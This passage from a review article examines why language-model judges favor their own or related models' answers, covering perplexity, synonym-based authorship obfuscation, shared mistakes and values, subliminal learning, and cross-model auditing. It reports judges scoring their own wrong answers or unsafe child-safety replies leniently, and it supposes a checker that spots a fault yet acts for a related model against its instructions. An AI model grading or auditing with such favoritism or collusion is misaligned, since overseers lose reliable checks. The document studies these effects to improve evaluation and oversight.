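GPT-4 had the highest bias, at 0.945 − 0.425 = 0.520. But even a perfect judge can have a high bias by this measure if human votes contain errors. Suppose a perfect judge's own answers are better in 95% of pairs, and humans identify the better answer 90% of the time. When humans prefer the other model's answer, they are usually wrong, so the judge agrees with them only 32% of the time. When they prefer the judge's answer, it agrees with them 99% of the time, so its bias is 0.67. GPT-4's case is similar, since humans preferred its answer in 88% of the pairs.

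To test the role of predictability, Wataoka and colleagues sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. They left out GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, whose perplexities they couldn't obtain. Four of the remaining six models (Vicuna 7B and 13B, Koala 13B and a version of Pythia 12B tuned by the Open Assistant project) favored low-perplexity answers more strongly than humans did. This preference changed little when one of the answers was the model's own. Several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also favored predictable answers more than humans did, though none of the answers were their own.

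Comparing the judges with humans partly controls for quality, because humans should also prefer predictable answers if those answers are better. However, random errors in the human votes would weaken the humans' measured preference for predictable answers, so a judge that tracked quality more closely would seem to favor them too strongly. The Open Assistant model is also a problem for the theory, because it favored predictable text and its own text was more predictable to it, yet its measured self-preference was slightly negative.

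Predictability was never measured for GPT-4, the most biased judge, and one of its verdicts suggests a different cause. A user had asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 gave one, while GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings. Humans preferred GPT-3.5's direct answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own. A faithful paraphrase would keep the disclaimer, so the two answers differ in content by the definition above. Wataoka and colleagues suggested that advanced models may favor answers that follow their own policies when the quality is similar.

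### What a correlation with predictability can mean

Perplexity depends on every token, including those that carry the content. Take two 50-token answers that are identical except for one number, and suppose the judge gives each of the other 49 tokens a probability of 1/2. If it gives the number in one answer a probability of 0.9 and the number in the other 0.001, the perplexities are 1.98 and 2.26. The second is 15% higher only because the judge gave that answer's number a lower probability. A judge that favors an answer containing a mistake it would also make would therefore seem to prefer predictable wording.

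Experiments on mathematics suggest that content can matter a lot. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) reports a test in which 72 student solutions that a model judge had graded badly were rewritten in a standard format, keeping the reasoning. If unfamiliar style had made the students' mistaken steps hard to predict, the rewriting should have made them easier to predict. But their average likelihood under a test model fell from 0.110 to 0.060, further below the 0.327 for mistakes by language models. The judge still graded 88.9% of the solutions badly. However, the rewriting may have introduced unusual wording of its own.

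Quality is another complication, since clear and coherent text is usually easier to predict than confused text. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), texts with higher perplexity under the judge model tended to get lower scores from it on all 11 qualities tested. Predictable text may be better in fluency and value, but the judge also tended to score it higher for originality and novelty, which is harder to justify. Either the judge favors predictable text in general, or its assessment of a text's overall quality affects all its scores.

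The correlation is also fairly weak in some settings. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in log-perplexity. Predictability could therefore account for only 9–16% of the variation (the square of the correlation). Even at the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when it was also in English.

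Pombal and colleagues tested whether self-preference disappears among texts of similar perplexity. For each of nine judges, they sorted all models' outputs into four groups by how predictable the outputs were to that judge. In the most predictable group, judges were 1.48 times as lenient toward their own faulty code as toward that of unrelated models. The ratio was 1.03 for medical conversations and 0.94 for following instructions, though the 0.94 was not clearly different from 1. The other groups contained too few of the judges' own outputs to be informative.

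Predictability therefore doesn't seem to explain all of the bias in programming. But a judge's own text may be more predictable than other text in the same group, so predictability could still have some effect within groups. The leniency of a verdict was more clearly related to whether the judge claimed to have written the code than to how predictable the code was.

Awuni and colleagues found that family preference fell by 61% after they adjusted for predictability, but this result has the same problem. The drop could reflect shared wording, shared beliefs or qualities that the judge has good reason to value. The team concluded that a direct test would have to change predictability while keeping quality fixed.

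### Two awkward facts

Predictability isn't enough to make a model claim a text as its own. G. found that Llama 3.1 70B denied having written memorized texts such as the Declaration of Independence, even though it processed them with very little uncertainty. Similarly, Ackerman and Panickssery found that Llama 3 8B's claims of authorship barely followed perplexity. These results don't rule out that a judge would give predictable texts higher scores, because the models said who wrote the texts and didn't rate their quality.

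In the four-family study, a general measure of similarity in meaning and style did not predict the judges' choices. This also counts against the idea that judges simply prefer text resembling their own. But the measure compares whole texts and can miss specific habits such as lists, formatting and hedging. Two answers with the same meaning can score as nearly identical even if one is much more predictable to the judge.

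### Trying to change predictability alone

Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether post-training increases a judge's taste for predictable writing. Each training stage of OLMo 2 and Zephyr judged 200 pairs of short stories by the other family. The researchers then fitted

probability of picking story x = a + b × (difference in surprise) + c × (difference in log length)

where surprise is the average negative log-probability per token and both differences are x minus the other story. A negative b means that the judge prefers the more predictable story.

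When asked which story was better, OLMo 2's base model had a b of −0.057 and its final version −0.069. For an average pair, whose stories differed by 0.40 nats per token, these are preferences of 2.3 and 2.8 percentage points. Zephyr leaned slightly the other way, with a b of +0.024 for its base model and +0.076 for its final version. Training could have added up to 2.7 points of preference for the more predictable story in an average pair, or about 5 in the pairs that differed most, without the study detecting it.

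This is evidence against a large general preference for predictable stories, but it doesn't settle the question for related models, because no judge evaluated stories from its own family. The researchers also measured surprise with base models, whereas the theory concerns how predictable a story is to the post-trained judge, and their results show that post-training changes this considerably. Each pair combined stories from different training stages, so a preference for predictable stories was hard to separate from a preference for stories from later stages.

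They therefore tried to make pairs of stories that differed in predictability but not in quality. A single model, Zephyr, wrote all the stories, and the two researchers rated a sample for coherence from 1 to 5 without knowing which story was which.

| Method for getting a less predictable story | Difference in surprise (nats per token) | Coherence of the less predictable stories | Coherence of the stories paired with them |
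|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for an improbable story | −0.03 | Not rated | Not rated |
| Making word choice more random | +0.77 | 2, 3, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Choosing among ordinary stories | +0.18 | 4.5, 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3.5, 4, 3 |

Asking Zephyr for an improbable story did not make its writing less predictable. The other two methods did, but some of the resulting stories contradicted themselves. In one story, a map shows a river that has not existed for centuries, and a character then asks how it can be missing from the map. The stories from both methods failed a quality rule chosen in advance, so the researchers never gave them to a judge. The raters preferred the more predictable story in six of the eight pairs, so a judge with the same preference might be right.

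### Rewriting both answers

Rewriting existing answers is less likely to produce flawed answers than generating improbable ones. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in a pair in the same "attractive" or "humorous" style. They again measured self-preference against a panel of outside judges, but left DeepSeek-V3 off the panel because it had rewritten the answers.

In the attractive style, bias fell from 18.7 points to 7.2 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B version. In the humorous style, it fell from 8.4 to 5.9 for the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B and from 2.0 to 1.2 for the 72B version. The changes for the two larger models are within the likely error of the reference judges.

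Style may not explain all of the large fall for Llama 3.1 8B. DeepSeek-V3 could have improved the weaker answers while rewriting them, and a smaller gap in quality would by itself reduce the apparent bias of a judge that often guesses. To check that rewriting had preserved the meaning, the researchers plotted numerical representations of the answers before and after, and the two sets largely overlapped, but such a plot would probably not show whether DeepSeek-V3 had corrected an error.

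A rewritten answer can keep the original's length, structure and order of points, which a more thorough paraphrase could change, so the bias that remained isn't a measure of values either. Removing style also reduced preference leakage but didn't eliminate it.

### Replacing two words

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, made a much smaller change to test whether judges would favor their own answers less if they had more trouble recognizing them. Their main judges were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. Each model answered multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words and gave a short reason for its choice.

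The judges then compared pairs in which exactly one answer was right. Mahbub and Feng discarded verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. In the harmful cases, where the judge's own answer was wrong, judges tended to prefer the answer they identified as their own (correlation 0.63). This doesn't show that recognition caused the preference, since a judge may also identify an answer as its own because it rates that answer as right.

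To disguise the judge's answer, Llama 3.3 70B replaced two words in its reason with synonyms, avoiding common function words and words from the question. The competitor's answer stayed the same. All five judges then chose their own wrong answers less often, and recognition fell most for the stronger models. Mahbub and Feng repeated the test with four more judges:

| Judge | Picks its own wrong answer | Recognizes its own answer | Change in overall accuracy |
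|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 73.2% → 66.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% | −0.26 points |
| Kimi K2 | 71.2% → 67.8% | 67.0% → 65.9% | +2.34 points |
| GPT-oss-20B | 71.7% → 68.6% | 76.2% → 72.9% | +2.33 points |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 39.4% → 36.1% | 46.2% → 42.8% | +0.05 points |

Overall accuracy also includes cases where the judge's own answer was right. Among the five main judges, accuracy rose by 5.35 points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.49 for both Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 4 Scout. It fell by 1.06 points for Llama 4 Maverick and by 2.80 for DeepSeek-V3. The synonyms evidently made DeepSeek-V3 favor its correct answers less, as well as its wrong ones.

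Lower quality doesn't seem to explain the effect. Thirty people made 2,500 comparisons of original and altered answers and showed no preference for either. The same edits changed a judge's verdicts much less when both answers came from other models. Mahbub and Feng took this as evidence that the edits worked by hiding authorship.

Predictability could produce the same pattern. A model's own text consists of words to which it assigns high probability, so an unexpected synonym should lower the text's probability more for that model than for others. Results from the four additional judges also provide little evidence that recognition is the link. Mistral Small improved the most, although it rarely recognized its own answers even before the edits, and Kimi's recognition barely changed. The experiment also lacks the comparison with another model's equally wrong answer that Roytburg and colleagues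 recommend, so it shows how the edits changed the judges' choices but not how much the judges favored their own answers at the start.

A similar experiment with code separates recognition from preference more clearly. Qwen3 Coder rewrote programs by Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B in a different coding style, keeping the comments and the output. Each Llama model compared its own faulty programs with correct ones from six other models. After the rewriting, Llama 3.1's average accuracy at picking the correct program rose from 25% to 30%, and Llama 3.3's from 32% to 48%. Recognition fell by only 2 to 4 points. Against GPT-3.5, Llama 3.3's accuracy rose from 22.7% to 54.5%, while its recognition was almost unchanged at about 14%. Some of these comparisons probably include only a few programs, and a new coding style may make a mistake easier to see. Even so, coding style seems to affect a model's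 choice without the model having to identify the author.

### When the preference came back

If unfamiliar wording puts the competitor's answer at a disadvantage, rewriting it in the judge's own style should help it. Mahbub and Feng tested this by having each judge paraphrase the competitor's answer. Contrary to their expectation, judges then identified their own answers more often and chose their own wrong answers more often.

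Mahbub and Feng's explanation, which they call shared belief, is that once style no longer distinguishes the answers, the judge relies on which one it agrees with. A judge that chose option B when answering the question will probably still think B is right, and will also expect its own answer to say B. This would explain why the preference persists even though the paraphrase should have made the competitor's answer more predictable. That persistence contradicts the idea that predictable wording is the only cause.

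But this doesn't fully explain why the preference increased. The competitor's original wording may have been persuasive, and the paraphrase may have removed that advantage. A judge may also write a less persuasive paraphrase of an answer it would mark wrong, even when told to preserve the meaning. The human quality check covered only the synonym replacements, so it can't rule this out.

A further experiment swapped the reasons to test whether style or belief had more influence on the judge. The judge's wrong option came with the competitor's reason, and the competitor's correct option came with a reason written by the judge. The three stronger judges (the two Llama 4 models and DeepSeek-V3) became more likely to choose the correct option. The two weaker judges became more likely to choose their original wrong option.

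Mahbub and Feng concluded that stronger models are drawn to their own writing, but the quality of the reasons could also explain both results. Strong models probably write better reasons than most of their competitors, and weak models write worse ones, so both groups may have chosen the option with the better reasons. To separate style from quality, an outside model would have to write equally good reasons for both options, once in the judge's style and once in the competitor's.

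All of these questions had a correct answer, so the belief that remained after paraphrasing was about what a passage said. To find out whether judges also favor answers that match their values, researchers need questions on which well-informed people can disagree.

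## Does the preference reflect shared values?

Shared mistakes probably explain part of the preference, but there is little evidence that shared values do. Some related models express similar opinions, and judges with the same base model can favor the same values. However, no experiment has shown that a judge scores a related model higher because the two share values.

A mistake is a wrong belief that an answer key can correct, such as thinking that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A value is a preference on a matter with no correct answer, such as whether privacy is more important than security. Paraphrasing preserves both, so it can't separate them. Preference leakage was stronger in writing than in mathematics, but this doesn't show that the preference reflects shared values, because writing leaves more room for both style and values.

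### Measuring shared mistakes

Two models that are both 90% accurate will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. To find out whether models also make the same mistakes, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much more two models agree than their accuracy alone would predict:

agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

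The observed part is the chance that the two models pick the same option on a multiple-choice question if each picks at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. The expected part is the same chance for two unrelated models of equal accuracy:

expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(n − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and n is the number of options. The second term assumes that unrelated models spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. An agreement of 0 means that the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 is the maximum.

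Goel and colleagues give an example with two questions, each with two options. The first model gives option A a probability of 0.9 on the first question and 0.8 on the second. The second model gives it 0.7 and 0.6. The correct answer is A on the first question and B on the second.

On the first question, the models pick the same option with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. On the second, the probability is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. The observed part is the average of the two, 0.61. Both models give the correct option an average probability of 0.55, so the expected part is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. The agreement is (0.61 − 0.505)/(1 − 0.505) = 0.21.

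An older measure, error consistency, would give these two models a perfect score of 1, because both are right on the first question and wrong on the second. It would also give a 1 to two models that are always wrong in different ways. The newer measure counts different wrong answers as disagreement. This difference matters because a judge is likely to accept only the mistakes it shares.

### Higher scores for models that agree with the judge

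Goel and colleagues had nine judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families assess the answers of up to 39 models. They used 8,707 difficult questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, chosen because they make sense without a list of options. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing an option and once in its own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure how much each model agreed with each judge. The judges then marked the written answers right or wrong without seeing the correct ones, and a model's score was the share marked right.

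All nine judges gave higher scores to models that agreed with them more. The correlation averaged 0.84 in the main analysis and 0.9 in an appendix that compares different measures of similarity. Much of this is unsurprising, because a capable judge tends to agree with other capable models, which also deserve higher scores. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of agreement while holding accuracy constant. These are the results for five of the judges:

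| Judge | Correlation with agreement, accuracy held constant | Change in score for 0.1 more agreement | Change in score for 10 points more accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 | +11.5 points | +5.3 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.65 | +7.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | +5.9 points | +5.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.42 | +4.7 points | +10.4 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.35 | +4.9 points | +10.2 points |

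The correlation remained statistically significant for every judge, ranging from 0.35 to 0.65. The largest judges' scores depended more on accuracy, while the smallest judges' scores mostly depended more on agreement.

The control for accuracy is imperfect because it uses the multiple-choice answers, whereas the judges scored the written ones. The models gave their multiple-choice answers without reasoning but reasoned step by step in their written answers. Most models were 5–10% less accurate in writing, but the chat versions of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 did unusually well. Five of the nine judges belong to these two families. If these judges' relatives wrote better answers than their multiple-choice results suggest, the judges had good reason to score them higher, and the analysis would attribute part of the difference to agreement.

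In one of the paper's examples, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's written answers as right and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama had the higher multiple-choice accuracy (51% against 41%). The gap looks like favoritism toward a smaller model from the same family, but part of it may exist because Qwen2.5 7B's written answers were better.

Shared mistakes also occur between models from different developers. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. Agreement was higher in the more accurate groups, so more capable models were more likely to make the same mistakes. If this trend has continued, the mistakes a judge shares with other models would lead it to favor strong models in general, and its preference for its own family would stand out less.

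### Why a relative's mistake can be convincing

A judge can mark a wrong answer from a model of the same family as correct without favoring that model, just as it can repeat an error when checking its own work. If the judge has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will accept "Sydney" from any model. A model of the same family benefits only because it is more likely to make the same mistake.

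This alone could produce the pattern that Goel and colleagues found. Imagine a judge that marks an answer right whenever it matches its own and wrong otherwise. The score it gives a model is then simply the observed part of the agreement formula, which can be rearranged as

score = expected + (1 − expected) × agreement

When accuracy is held constant, the expected agreement is fixed, so the score must rise with observed agreement. Suppose a judge is 60% accurate and a model is 50% accurate on questions with ten options. Their expected agreement is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5/9 = 0.32, and an increase of 0.1 in observed agreement raises the score by 6.8 points.

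The actual increases for the nine judges ranged from 4.1 to 11.5 points. The comparison is rough, because real judges also read the reasoning and may change their minds. But it shows that an effect of this size doesn't require any preference for related models.

The judges accepted many wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B was too lenient even with weak models, while Qwen2.5 72B caught weak models' mistakes well but became too lenient as the models improved. Goel and colleagues point out that stronger models also agree more with Qwen2.5 72B, which fits their explanation. Strong models may also make mistakes that are harder to spot, regardless of what answer the judge itself would give.

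The researchers call the pattern "affinity bias" but say they haven't established its cause. To do so, they would need to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, and there is no accepted way to do this.

A simpler test would use questions on which a relative and an unrelated model give the same wrong answer. If the judge accepts both equally often, shared mistakes are enough to explain the higher scores. If it accepts the relative's more often, something else about the relative's answer must matter, such as its style. Roytburg and colleagues made this comparison for judges' own answers. Repeating it for relatives would show how much of family preference shared mistakes don't explain.

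### What judges give weight to

Judges can also disagree when neither answer contains a mistake. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied such disagreements by separating the differences a judge detects between two answers from how much each quality affects its choice. Twenty-one judges picked the better answer in each of 50,013 pairs. They also compared the answers on 87 qualities, such as clarity, detail and caution, seeing each pair in both orders.

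Judges that chose different winners still agreed on which answer had more of a given quality 85.9% of the time, a figure that excludes two judges with severe position bias. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 on which of two home workout plans was better overall. Yet all 19 found one plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight found the other more insightful.

To estimate what each judge cared about, Cao and colleagues fitted

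probability of picking answer A = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

where σ is the logistic function, b is a constant, each d records which answer the judge thought had more of one quality, and each w is the weight of that quality in the judge's choices. A judge's weights were nearly the same when estimated from different halves of the data, with a reliability of at least 0.91. Between judges, the weights had an average correlation of only 0.61. Random error can't explain most of that difference, so judges appear to have stable priorities that differ from one model to another.

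Models in the same family can have different priorities. Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

Mistakes and values are hard to separate even here. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more harmful 91.5% of the time, but on which was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time. Some disagreements that look like differences in priorities may therefore be disagreements about the facts. The weights also describe a judge's choices, not how it reaches them, and a judge may weigh the same quality differently from question to question.

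### Do related models share values?

Shared values can explain family preference only if related models have more similar values than unrelated ones. The best evidence that a base model influences a judge's values comes from *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, which compared how ten reward models scored one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", and those built on Llama to words about individual achievement, such as "success". In an earlier comparison of two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the one built on Llama to variations of "Freedom".

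The Llama and Gemma models that the judges were built from had the same leanings when they wrote. In all 21 comparisons between a Llama 3 and a Gemma 2 chat model, the Llama model leaned toward "Freedom" over "Love" relative to the Gemma model. So a judge tends to reward the answers its base model tends to write. This could lead a judge to prefer related models' answers without recognizing them.

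In a one-word answer, however, wording and content are the same. "Freedom" expresses a value, but it is also the more predictable answer for Llama, so the result fits both explanations. The reward models' rankings reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever, so they weren't simply giving certain words high scores regardless of the question. But the study compared only two model families, and a preference for certain single words may have little effect on how a judge scores a full answer.

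Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, more directly compared two fine-tunes of the same base, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Nous Research's Hermes 3.1, which differ in post-training. They were among eight models whose stated preferences Hung measured. The preferences concerned 15 outcomes for the models themselves, including shutdown, losing their memory between conversations and human oversight. Hung used five prompt formats, such as a choice between two outcomes or a trade-off between points and an unpleasant condition.

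Llama's preferences had a correlation of only 0.05 with those of Hermes. The correlations were much higher with three models built on other bases, at 0.60 for DeepSeek, 0.58 for GLM and 0.57 for GPT. Taken at face value, this means that post-training affects preferences much more than the base does.

But Hermes gave usable answers to only 37.1% of the questions. Over half of its answers were in the wrong format, and nearly a third of all its responses hit the length limit. Its preferences had a correlation of at most 0.26 with those of any model, as expected if they were mostly noise. The comparison also used only fifteen outcomes. If these are treated as a random sample, the 95% interval is about −0.5 to 0.5 for the correlation of 0.05, and about 0.1 to 0.9 for the correlation of 0.60. Hung concludes that the result is consistent with a dominant role for post-training but does not establish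 it.

The prompt format was also a problem, because 87.6% of the differences in preferences between models changed with the format among the five models with complete data, which did not include Llama or Hermes. Even reliable preferences about a model's own treatment would be weak evidence of how it judges other models' answers.

Opinions on public issues seem to be more similar within families. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, such as privacy against national security, or cats against dogs. A model saw a list of the opinions that other AI agents supported and had to choose one of the two. The researchers varied the size of the majority and fitted

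probability of choosing the first opinion = ½ × {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

where m is the share of agents supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second, β is how strongly the model follows the majority, and h is the model's own bias. If h is 0.3, the model leans toward the first opinion when the group is evenly split. It becomes undecided when m is −0.3, meaning that 65% of the others support the second opinion.

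Most models' biases were positively correlated, so models generally leaned the same way. The correlation tended to be stronger within a family, for example between the 12B and 27B versions of Gemma 3. This is the most direct evidence that models in the same family share opinions, but these were mostly different sizes from one developer, not fine-tunes of one base. Many of the 100 pairs also overlap, with several about guns, abortion or free speech, so they cover fewer independent opinions than their number suggests.

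The results for Hermes and Gemma can both be right. Llama and Hermes share a base model, but different developers post-trained them in different ways. The two Gemma models probably had similar post-training but no common base. If post-training determines most of a chat model's opinions, Llama and Hermes should differ and the Gemma models should agree. The results for reward models suggest that the base also has some influence, at least when two judges have the same later training.

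A preference can also pass between models with a common starting point through text that doesn't mention it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025, as Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instructed a teacher model to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers, then fine-tuned a student copy of the same model, without the instruction, on those numbers alone. The student sometimes became more likely to name cats as its favorite animal. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some, but it was much weaker. When teacher and student started as the same small Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than every comparison student, but only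 14% did when the two had different architectures. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect usually disappeared if the student's instructions differed between training and testing. These experiments aren't evidence of affinity, because no model judged another's text and a student's preference for cats doesn't imply a preference for its teacher.

### Setting style against values

To find out whether style or values matter more, an experiment would have to make a judge choose between an answer in a relative's style that goes against the judge's priorities and an answer in an unrelated style that agrees with them. No one seems to have published such an experiment. Cao and colleagues come closest, since their method can measure a judge's priorities, but their main experiments don't set those priorities against a relative's style.

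A full version would need four answers to each question, combining two styles with two positions. The questions should have no correct answer, so that shared mistakes can't affect the result. Suppose the judge gives these average scores, which are invented for illustration:

| Position | Relative's style | Unrelated model's style |
|---|---|---|
| The judge agrees | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| The judge disagrees | 6.2 | 5.8 |

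The relative's style raises the judge's score by 0.4 points, and a position the judge agrees with raises it by 1.8. The judge therefore scores an answer it agrees with in the unrelated model's style (7.6) above one it disagrees with in the relative's style (6.2). A second judge, from the unrelated model's family, would have to score the same answers to test whether the 0.4 points reflect a preference for family. If it also gave the relative's style an extra 0.4 points, that style would be better.

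Even a strong effect of values might contribute little to family preference, because unrelated models can share the judge's values too. If the two effects simply add up, the relative's average advantage over the unrelated model is

advantage = style effect + (difference in how often the two models agree with the judge) × values effect

If the relative takes the judge's side on 70% of questions and the unrelated model does so on 60%, shared values add 0.18 points (0.1 × 1.8), less than half as much as style. De Marzo and colleagues found that most models lean the same way on most issues, so the difference in agreement may well be small.

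Measuring the judge's priorities would be the hardest part. Hung found that a model's stated preferences can change with the prompt format, so the researchers would need to ask in several ways and check the answers against the judge's actual choices. Telling the judge which criteria to use wouldn't solve the problem. When Cao and colleagues gave Qwen3.5 4B the six qualities that best predicted the reference verdicts, it matched those verdicts more often, but the weights it gave to different qualities moved slightly further from those that best fit the verdicts.

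An easier version could use existing pairs of answers whose source models are known. Researchers could add a term to Cao and colleagues' equation for whether an answer comes from the judge's family, then see how much that term shrinks when they include the qualities of the answers. Adding stylistic qualities, such as length, separately from those that reflect values, such as caution, would show which group accounts for more of the family preference. Only an experiment that changes the answers could show that either group causes it.

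## Does the affinity matter when related models check or deal with one another?

When models check one another's work, shared blind spots are better documented than favoritism, and there is little evidence that models cooperate more because they are related. These problems need different remedies. A lenient checker excuses faults in a related model's work that it would flag in an unrelated model's, so using an unrelated checker solves the problem. A checker with a blind spot misses the fault whichever model made it, so an unrelated checker helps only if it makes different mistakes. A cooperating checker may detect the fault and still act for the other model's benefit, even against its own instructions.

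### Leniency in a child-safety test

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond to 500 prompts involving risks to children, such as a child in crisis relying on a chatbot instead of seeking help. The benchmark is meant to expose gaps in developers' safety policies, so a lenient judge could miss a real gap. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored each response, including their own, from 1 (safe) to 5 (seriously harmful).

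To measure favoritism, the researchers counted any score of at least 1.7 as a verdict of "unacceptable" and fitted

log-odds of "unacceptable" = constant + β × (same family) + response-model effect + judge effect

The last two terms adjust for the quality of each model's responses and the strictness of each judge. Across 7,489 verdicts, β was −0.350, which multiplies the odds of an "unacceptable" verdict by about 0.70. If outside judges would flag a response 30% of the time, a judge from the same family would flag it about 23% of the time.

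But "same family" here almost certainly means the same model. The equation covers five response models, which with 500 prompts and three judges gives 7,500 verdicts, matching the data apart from a few missing outputs. Three of the five models are the judges themselves, and the other two, Grok 4.1 and Kimi K2, have no related judge, so the estimate measures self-preference. The benchmark also tested Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, and adding them to the equation would test whether judges are lenient toward related models.

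It may also partly reflect blind spots, since a model that mistakes an unsafe reply for a safe one will tend to both write and approve it.

The leniency did not change the ranking much. GPT-5.4 had the highest failure rate of the seven models, at 58.0%, although it was one of the judges. Claude Opus 4.6 still had a low failure rate when the researchers removed its scores from the panel. In the standard version, however, Opus strongly influences its own grade. Its scores make up 70% of the weighted average, a share chosen to match human ratings, and a response fails if the average reaches 1.7. A 2 from Opus is enough to fail a response. If Opus gives a 1, the response fails only if GPT-5.4 gives at least a 3.

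Evidence on true siblings comes from medicine. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* reviews a study in which Philipp and colleagues had nine judges assess five models' work on clinical questions, with physicians as the reference. Judges favored siblings by 6.6 points in the GPT family and 11.5 in the Gemma family. Judges can therefore be lenient toward related models on serious subjects, though shared medical misconceptions could produce the same result.

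### Is a relative a worse auditor?

A second model can also check a judge's reasoning before the verdict becomes final. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions: a claim that most people chose a certain option (bandwagon), an expert endorsement (authority), an irrelevant remark (distraction) or the user's own opinion (sycophancy). One model answered, then an auditor that had not been warned about bias read its reasoning and gave the final answer. The table shows the accuracy of the final answers. Each figure is based on 200 questions.

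| Model and auditor | Bandwagon | Authority | Distraction | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, no auditor | 83.0% | 66.5% | 95.5% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, audited by Qwen2.5 72B | 83.5% | 74.0% | 92.7% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, audited by GPT-4o | 88.7% | 82.8% | 94.0% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, audited by GLM-5 | 57.5% | 71.5% | 93.0% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, audited by MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.5% | 62.0% | 90.5% | 82.5% |
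| Qwen2.5 72B, audited by DeepSeek-V3 | 41.5% | 58.5% | 79.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, audited by Kimi-K2.5 | 40.0% | 50.0% | 80.5% | 71.5% |

Wang and colleagues concluded that same-family auditing is not enough. It raised accuracy on the authority cue from 66.5% to 74.0%, but GPT-4o did better as an auditor on three of the four biases. This isn't a direct comparison, because the Qwen auditor checked a 7B model while GPT-4o checked a 72B model. Also, the 66.5% is the 72B model's accuracy working alone, while the 74.0% is its accuracy after reading a smaller model's reasoning. With 200 questions, the 7.5-point difference is only about 1.6 standard errors if the two runs are independent.

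Four of the five outside auditors were less accurate than the Qwen pair on both bandwagon and authority bias. Averaged over all five, outside auditing was less accurate than no auditing on every bias except sycophancy. Kimi-K2.5 answered 87.5% of the bandwagon questions correctly on its own but only 40.0% after reading Qwen's reasoning, so an independent model can evidently lose its independence by reading another model's argument.

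The researchers also measured how differently the models behave by comparing their responses to five probe prompts. The GPT models, which included the best auditor on three biases, were about as close to the Qwen models as members of one family are to each other. Kimi, the worst auditor on two biases, was the most distant model in the group. Five prompts are a small sample, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that more distant models make better auditors.

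All five outside auditors were 4.5 to 12.5 points more accurate than the Qwen pair on a separate set of preference judgments, in which the prompt included the user's preference.

Choosing auditors by their record worked better than choosing them by family. Wang and colleagues scored each auditor for every type of bias, giving half the weight to its success in correcting Qwen on practice questions. Accuracy on new questions was 88.4% with the chosen auditors, 82.4% with GPT-4o auditing every bias, and 80.5% with no auditor. When they ignored the practice results and used only distance from Qwen and resistance to bias, the method chose Kimi every time and accuracy fell to 66.0%.

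### Errors that coincide without favoritism

Judges can make the same mistakes even when there is no model to favor. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The judges were not grading another model's answer, so leniency could not affect the result.

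If the nine judges' errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 94% of the time. The vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but independent errors would produce fewer than one such item on average. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Kohli converts the overlap into a number of independent votes:

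effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

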